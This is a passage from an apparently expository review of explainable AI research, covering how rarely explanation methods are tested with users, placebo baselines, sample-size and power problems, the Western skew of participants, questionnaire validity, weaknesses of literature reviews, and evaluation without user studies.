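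The two large reviews do not show how many field experiments or long-term studies exist. Neither team searched specifically for such studies, and both reviews covered only healthcare, so their results cannot be used to estimate the number in finance, public services or consumer products.

Still, time is one good reason to expect clinical work to differ from a laboratory task. In several of the studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, users considered time pressure and the difficulty of the case when deciding whether they wanted an explanation. Pisirir and colleagues, who compared prose explanations with bullet points, suggest that a full account is better suited to reviewing a decision afterwards, for example in a clinical meeting. The clinicians' wish for depth may therefore be compatible with a short explanation on the screen, if the full one is available later. An experiment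 that gives people one explanation at the moment of decision cannot detect the benefit of having a full one for later review.

Another difference is responsibility. Users in one study said they should not rely on the system completely and were "concerned with liability and responsibility" if they followed it and the patient came to harm. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues point out that it is still unclear who is responsible when a clinician follows an AI recommendation. This concern could make doctors more careful than paid participants in an online experiment. It could also make them less careful, if they find it easier to defend following the system than overruling it. In that case, a detailed explanation might serve mainly as a justification for the patient's record.

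Repeated use may matter even more. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues argue that reliance develops as people keep using a system, but most of the healthcare studies tested a prototype on a single occasion. Over several months, a radiologist could learn which kinds of scan the model gets wrong and check those more carefully, or could get used to the heat maps and stop looking at them. An hour-long study can't show which happens, because it mostly records first impressions.

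The prototype studies contain some hints about how habits might form. One user of a tool for classifying medical articles gave up on it after finding obvious mistakes. Others felt insecure when they saw errors in the sentences the tool highlighted as its reasons. Giving up could be reasonable if the tool was poor, but a few conspicuous errors could also put people off a system that is usually right.

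Clinicians may also pay attention to explanations mainly when a prediction surprises them. In a study of software that identifies sleep stages from brain recordings, one user went back to the recordings whenever her judgement differed from the system's, to see whether her reasoning was strong enough to overrule it. Four of the healthcare studies found a similar link between unexpected predictions and curiosity. This is a sensible way to save time, but a clinician who makes the same mistake as the system will not be surprised and may never open the explanation. A hospital could measure how often this happens by logging when staff open explanations and comparing the logs with patients' final diagnoses.

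## Audits of the research: who was studied, how, and how well

Researchers can publish a new way of explaining a model after checking it on a computer but never showing it to users. Several teams have counted how often explanations are tested on people, and their results differ enormously, mainly because they counted different things.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

The lowest figure, 0.7%, comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 with terms for explainable AI in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had a phrase suggesting that people had evaluated something, such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation". They discarded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 reported a study with people.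 Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

The weak point is the second search, which looked for a word such as "human" or "user" followed by "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The search terms did not include "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 200 participants". Suh and colleagues did not check the other 18,001 papers for studies with people, so the true number could be much higher than 128. Nora Smith, the librarian who helped them, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that searching for papers with human evaluators quickly gets messy.

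Other searches suggest that the undercount is large. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, found 220 user studies published by July 2022. They searched more databases, but their search terms also included "user study". Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 papers with user studies. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be at least 3.3%, nearly five times the published figure. Suh and colleagues pointed out that even ten times as many studies would amount to only 7%.

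*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) found a much higher share in a narrower set of papers. It covered 606 papers from 12 computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, of which 312 introduced an explanation method. About one in five of the 312 included a user study, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked sensible. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) puts the share with user studies at 22%. It also reports that 23% were evaluated with domain experts, but this is probably a share of the user studies, since only 22% of the papers involved people.

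In a newer count, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found user studies in 11% of 617 explainability papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Their paper, *Position*, is separate from Pičulin's, whose title starts with the same word. A language model coded the 617 papers by answering 20 questions about each. The team checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22, but 25 answers spread over 20 questions are too few to show much about how well the model recognised user studies.

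| Papers in the count | With a study on people | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 18,254 with explainability terms in the title or abstract (Suh and colleagues) | 128 | 0.7% |
| The 237 of these that also had a phrase suggesting human evaluation and were on topic | 128 | 54% |
| 312 that introduced an explanation method, 2014–2020 (Nauta and colleagues) | About 69 | 22% |
| 617 on explainability, 2023–2024 (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | About 68 | 11% |

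The top two rows describe the same 128 studies, so changing the denominator alone raises the share from 0.7% to 54%. A large denominator also includes papers that hardly need a user study. For example, Suh and colleagues mention scientists who use explanations to make discoveries, which other specialists can check directly. In the 2026 count, 19% of the papers were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal computations, which researchers often do for their own understanding. The lower share in 2023–2024 is therefore not good evidence that testing has declined since 2020.

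Most papers introducing an explanation method do not test it on people. The two counts from conferences suggest that between a tenth and a quarter do. But there are now hundreds of user studies, so their quality matters at least as much as their number.

According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), publishing culture in computer science often discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such papers contain nothing new. If failures tend to stay unpublished, reviews of published studies will make explanations look more useful than they are.

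### Baselines and placebo explanations

Pičulin and colleagues argue that explainable AI cannot advance without better user studies. They report methodological shortcomings in most of the studies they analysed. Common shortcomings are too little information to reproduce the study, no discussion of limitations, and no comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation. The participants and tasks also tend to differ from those in real use.

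A baseline is what people would do or think without the explanation. Suppose a bank shows a model's recommendations with explanations to 100 clerks, and 80 say they trust the model. The bank cannot attribute this trust to the explanations unless it knows how many clerks would have trusted the model without them.

A placebo explanation, like the empty ones in the Social Security experiment, only looks like an explanation. For the refused loan, it might read: "The model compared this application with patterns in earlier applications and found that refusal was the appropriate result." This would be true of any refusal. If people respond to it as they do to a real explanation, they are responding to the presence of an explanation, not its content. They may look at the case for longer because there is something to read, or think better of the system because its developers seem to have made an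 effort.

An experiment with three groups can separate these effects. The results below are invented.

| What clerks see | Average trust, out of 5 | Loans judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.2 | 70% |
| Recommendation and placebo explanation | 3.6 | 70% |
| Recommendation and real explanation | 3.7 | 74% |

Most of the half-point increase in trust came from having any explanation at all. Without the placebo group, the bank would attribute the whole increase to the explanation's content. The content did account for all of the improvement in accuracy.

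Studies still need a group that gets no explanations, because a placebo can have effects of its own. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, placebo explanations were not significantly more satisfying than none, perhaps because people found them annoying to read. A placebo must also be empty rather than misleading, because a real explanation could outperform a misleading one without being any good. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 60-participant experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2019) in which meaningless explanations made it harder for people to judge how well a system performed.

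Beating a placebo does not show that an explanation is true, since a detailed but false account of the model could also raise trust. A small experiment can easily miss a real difference between an explanation and a placebo, so finding no significant difference does not show that the two are equivalent. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* took the lack of a significant difference in satisfaction as support for its hypothesis that people would be equally satisfied with useful and placebo explanations. Showing that the two are practically equal requires enough participants to rule out any difference large enough to matter.

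### Sample sizes and sweeping conclusions

Few researchers explain how they chose their sample size. Peters and Carman found no such explanation in 194 of the 220 studies they reviewed (88%), and only 11 studies were described as preliminary or exploratory. None of the 27 purely qualitative studies explained their sample size, though interviewers can justify a small sample by showing that further interviews stopped producing new ideas.

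For experiments, the usual justification is a power analysis, which estimates how many people researchers need to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 did not report one. For a comparison of two equal groups, an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level requires roughly:

people per group = 15.7 / SMD²

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.5 requires about 63 people per group, and an effect of 0.2 requires about 390. Haag found that adding explanations to AI advice produced an average gain of only 0.09, which would require more than 1,900 people per group. An experiment with 50 per group would have about a 7% chance of detecting that gain, close to the 5% chance of a false alarm if explanations did nothing. To reach significance, its estimate would have to be at least about 0.4, which would exaggerate the true effect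 more than fourfold.

Peters and Carman also looked for unrestricted conclusions, meaning those that referred to people, users or another broad group in general instead of the people in the study. Of the 220 papers, 150 (68%) contained at least one, and 127 of those 150 gave no reason for their sample size. For example, Cheng and colleagues concluded from the admissions experiment, which had 199 participants and used one simple model, that "people do not fully trust algorithms for various reasons".

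This measure partly reflects writing style. Peters and Carman suggest using the past tense, so that "people prefer" becomes "participants preferred". The change makes the sentence more accurate, but a paper could pass the test by making it and still give readers the same broad impression in its abstract and recommendations. The coding was also strict, since one unrestricted sentence was enough to classify a whole paper.

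The evidence is ambiguous on whether papers with broader conclusions had larger samples. Among the quantitative studies, papers with unrestricted conclusions did not have significantly larger samples (p = 0.061), but the difference became significant when Peters and Carman excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed (p = 0.027). A larger sample does not always justify a broader claim. A sample of a thousand people from one American website can give a precise estimate for that group that is inaccurate for retired loan applicants in Portugal.

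More worryingly, they found that of 152 studies that aimed to test only lay users, 107 showed no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background. Some of these "lay users" may have been programmers, and people who know computer science or AI can respond differently to explanations. Even so, 84 of the 107 papers drew unrestricted conclusions.

### Who took part

In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), Peters and Carman examined where participants came from. They selected 206 studies from the same July 2022 search, using slightly different rules, so their review covers largely the same papers and is not independent evidence. They classified countries as WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) or non-WEIRD. About 12% of the world's population lives in WEIRD countries.

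| Participants | Studies | Studies with an unrestricted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| From WEIRD countries only | 87 | 63 |
| From both kinds of country | 11 | 7 |
| From other countries only | 9 | 5 |
| Country or region not reported | 99 | Not analysed |

Of the 107 studies that reported a country or region, 81% had only WEIRD participants, and 53 included people from the United States. The other 99 studies did not report either, so the share among all 206 is uncertain, but it is at least 42%. Researchers in 193 of the 206 papers showed no awareness that culture might limit how far their results apply.

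Culture could matter because people explain behaviour differently across cultures. In psychological studies, participants from countries such as the United States tended to explain a person's actions by their character, beliefs or attitudes, while participants from India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited social norms or circumstances. For example, one observer may say that a nurse helps a patient because she is kind, and another that she helps because it is her job.

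Peters and Carman think that AI explanations resemble the first kind when they describe the internal factors that led to a model's output. Researchers focused on such explanations in 183 of the 206 studies, and considered ones that cited external factors, such as social rules or context, in seven. For the refused loan, an explanation of the first kind would be that the model gave a lot of weight to the two running loans. One of the second kind might be that the bank's lending rules call for caution with applicants who have other debts. If many people expect the second kind, the usual designs may not satisfy them.

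The evidence for this is indirect. The psychological studies concern how people explain one another's behaviour, and several date from the 1980s and 1990s. None of the 206 studies compared responses to the two kinds of AI explanation, and Peters and Carman acknowledge that the data to settle the question do not yet exist. The analogy is also debatable, because a feature attribution mostly lists facts about the applicant rather than inner motives of the model. Country is a crude proxy for culture, since people within a country differ a great deal.

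Peters and Carman cite some experiments that are closer to the choices designers face. Participants from East Asia preferred more detailed explanations than Western participants did, and were more inclined to sort objects by similarity. The first result could affect how much an explanation should include, and the second might make example-based explanations more appealing. Both are reasons to test AI explanations in several countries, but they are too far removed from loan decisions to justify a different design for each country.

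Researchers also often choose participants for convenience. Sixty of the 206 studies recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 80% of its workers are in the United States, according to research that Peters and Carman cite. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* also describes online panels as a common substitute for real users. Among the studies with people that Suh and colleagues found, many recruited students, some had only two or three domain experts, and 13 did not report their number of participants.

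Participants' knowledge may explain some of the conflicting results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends reporting what participants know about the subject, AI and data analysis. Most studies that report this knowledge rely on self-ratings. A short test would be better, since a clerk who has used many charts may claim expertise in data analysis and still misread a feature attribution. The survey also recommends repeating earlier studies with different kinds of users, which would show whether a result from crowd workers holds for loan clerks.

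### What the measurements mean

Many researchers write their own questions, and some are very crude. Suh and colleagues describe evaluations that amounted to asking people whether they thought something was explainable, yes or no. Others asked people to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. Being preferred in such a comparison is weak evidence that the new explanation is good.

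Researchers validate a questionnaire by checking that questions meant to measure the same thing get consistent answers, and that the score changes when it should. Home-made questions may fail either check. A bank clerk who agrees with "I trust the system" could mean that the model is usually right, that the bank is honest about the model's limits, or that following the model is safer than arguing with a manager. An average of these answers is hard to interpret.

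Different studies also use the same word for different things. In the 2019 experiments on explanation fidelity, for instance, "trust" meant both a rating and how far people changed their answers towards the model's, which is closer to reliance. A reviewer who combines the two could conclude that findings on trust conflict, when the explanation changed people's behaviour but not their attitude.

Even objective tests can measure the wrong thing. Studies often test understanding by asking people what a model will predict, but if the task is easy, people can answer correctly by solving it themselves. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* raises this problem for accurate image models. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model and the participant are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 90.5% of cases, so a participant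 who knows nothing about the model will seem to understand it very well. Including many cases that the model gets wrong would reveal the problem.

These differences make studies hard to combine. Rong and colleagues selected 97 user studies for *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022). According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, they found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and joint performance, which they attributed mainly to differences in evaluation methods. That is probably part of the reason, but different participants, tasks and models could produce inconsistent results even if every study used the same questionnaire.

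*User-Centered Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Al-Ansari, Al-Thani and Al-Mansoori, 2024) reviews the methods of 101 studies across ten domains, selected from 3,414 published between 2018 and 2023. It discusses the strengths and weaknesses of different ways to collect data and recruit participants, and proposes a six-pillar framework for planning a user study. Zhang and colleagues suggest the simpler step of having researchers follow standard reporting guidelines and share their materials, such as tasks, scenarios and prototypes. Another team could then repeat a study exactly, or change only the participants. Sharing materials would also make the faults in a poor questionnaire easier to find, though it would not by itself make the questionnaire valid.

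### Weaknesses of the reviews

Reviews are affected by the problems of the studies they include, and can add others, such as double counting. For example, the later of the reviews by Laato and Haque includes almost all of the studies in the earlier one. Ten reviews that agree may therefore rest on much less evidence than they seem to, and if one influential study is wrong, all ten can repeat its mistake.

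Another problem is counting themes instead of effects, as in Haque's table of outcomes. Counting how many studies found a significant effect is also misleading when the studies are small. Suppose explanations have a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations in 20 experiments with 50 people per group. Each experiment has about a 32% chance of a significant result, so only about six or seven would report a benefit. A reviewer might call the evidence mixed, although the true effect was the same in every experiment. A meta-analysis would avoid this error because it also uses the non-significant estimates.

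Many reviewers also give weak studies the same weight as strong ones. A 2024 review of 29 earlier reviews, which together covered more than two thousand papers, found that those reviews often did not assess the quality of their studies. This can change a review's conclusions, since Haag found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias.

Most reviewers have missed the sampling problems too. Peters and Carman analysed 34 reviews of user studies and found that 28 did not mention that culture, context or social setting might affect how people respond to explanations. Two teams of reviewers, including Laato and colleagues, recognised the value of reporting where participants came from. Only one team warned against overgeneralising, and they then overgeneralised some results themselves. In 28 of the 34 reviews, reviewers drew conclusions that went beyond the people studied. Laato and colleagues,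 for example, wrote that users tend to treat AI as human and may benefit from humanlike explanations.

The age of the evidence is harder to correct. Laato's search began in 2020, and Haque, Deck, and Peters and Carman all searched between July and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release that November. Their reviews mostly cover systems that gave a prediction with a chart or short text, so they offer little guidance on explanations that users can question in conversation, or on AI agents that act for them. Some older findings may still apply. For example, people's tendency to follow persuasive but wrong advice also appeared in later experiments with language models.

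### The case for research without user studies

Not every explanation method needs a user study at the start. According to *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, researchers disagree on whether user evaluation is crucial. Nauta and colleagues present arguments on both sides and describe Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, which has three levels of evaluation. At the top level, experts use explanations for real work. At the middle level, lay people do a simplified version of the task. At the bottom level, researchers compute measures without participants, for example by changing an input that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the model's output changes.

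The bottom level costs less and suits methods that are not ready for users. It can also test whether an explanation correctly describes the model, which users cannot judge. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) showed that some heat maps for image models look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using the model. A viewer may find such a map convincing because it outlines the right object. They tested heat maps by replacing the model's learned values with random ones. If a heat map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining what the model has learned.

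User studies can also make the wrong methods look good. Nauta and colleagues cite critics who argue that people favour simple explanations that match their expectations. A radiologist, for example, may prefer a plausible heat map to an accurate one. This is a good argument against using ratings to judge accuracy. Researchers who claim that a method helps people still need user studies, because an accurate explanation can be incomprehensible or irrelevant to a decision.

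Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have kept inventing explanation methods without first establishing what an explanation is, what properties it needs, how to evaluate it and what users should do with it. Of the 617 papers they counted, 77% proposed new methods and 11% formally defined the goal of the work. They want researchers to prioritize these foundations, but do not call for a pause in developing methods. They also exempt research on model internals whose main purpose is scientific understanding.

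Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners suggests the problem affects practice. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only four had evaluated theirs with a user study. Yet 26 found explanation methods at least moderately helpful. The team warns that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that in earlier research, some people were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. The respondents had also worked with explanation methods, so their answers are weak evidence of what end users gain.

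Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning researchers could see their models improve on shared tests, while explainability has no comparable sign of progress. This is their answer to the strongest objection to their position, that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, hopes that the field will eventually agree on a challenge like ImageNet, the image classification test that guided progress in computer vision. Such a challenge would help researchers compare how accurately methods describe models, but it would be less suitable for measuring usefulness, because a clerk, an applicant and a radiologist need different information. The position paper does not recommend a single benchmark for studies with people.

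As a compromise, it proposes that researchers first check, with people doing a specific task, whether a computed measure predicts how well explanations work. If it does, they could then use the measure to compare new methods with less effort. Such checks are overdue even for basic properties such as correctness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers had assumed more correct explanations would improve understanding, without running experiments that controlled how correct the explanations were.

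A bank could apply this by giving clerks feature attributions of varying accuracy and counting how many of the model's mistakes the clerks catch. If more accurate attributions help them catch more, the bank's developers could use the accuracy score to choose between new versions. They would need to repeat the test before using the score for letters to applicants, who need explanations for different purposes.
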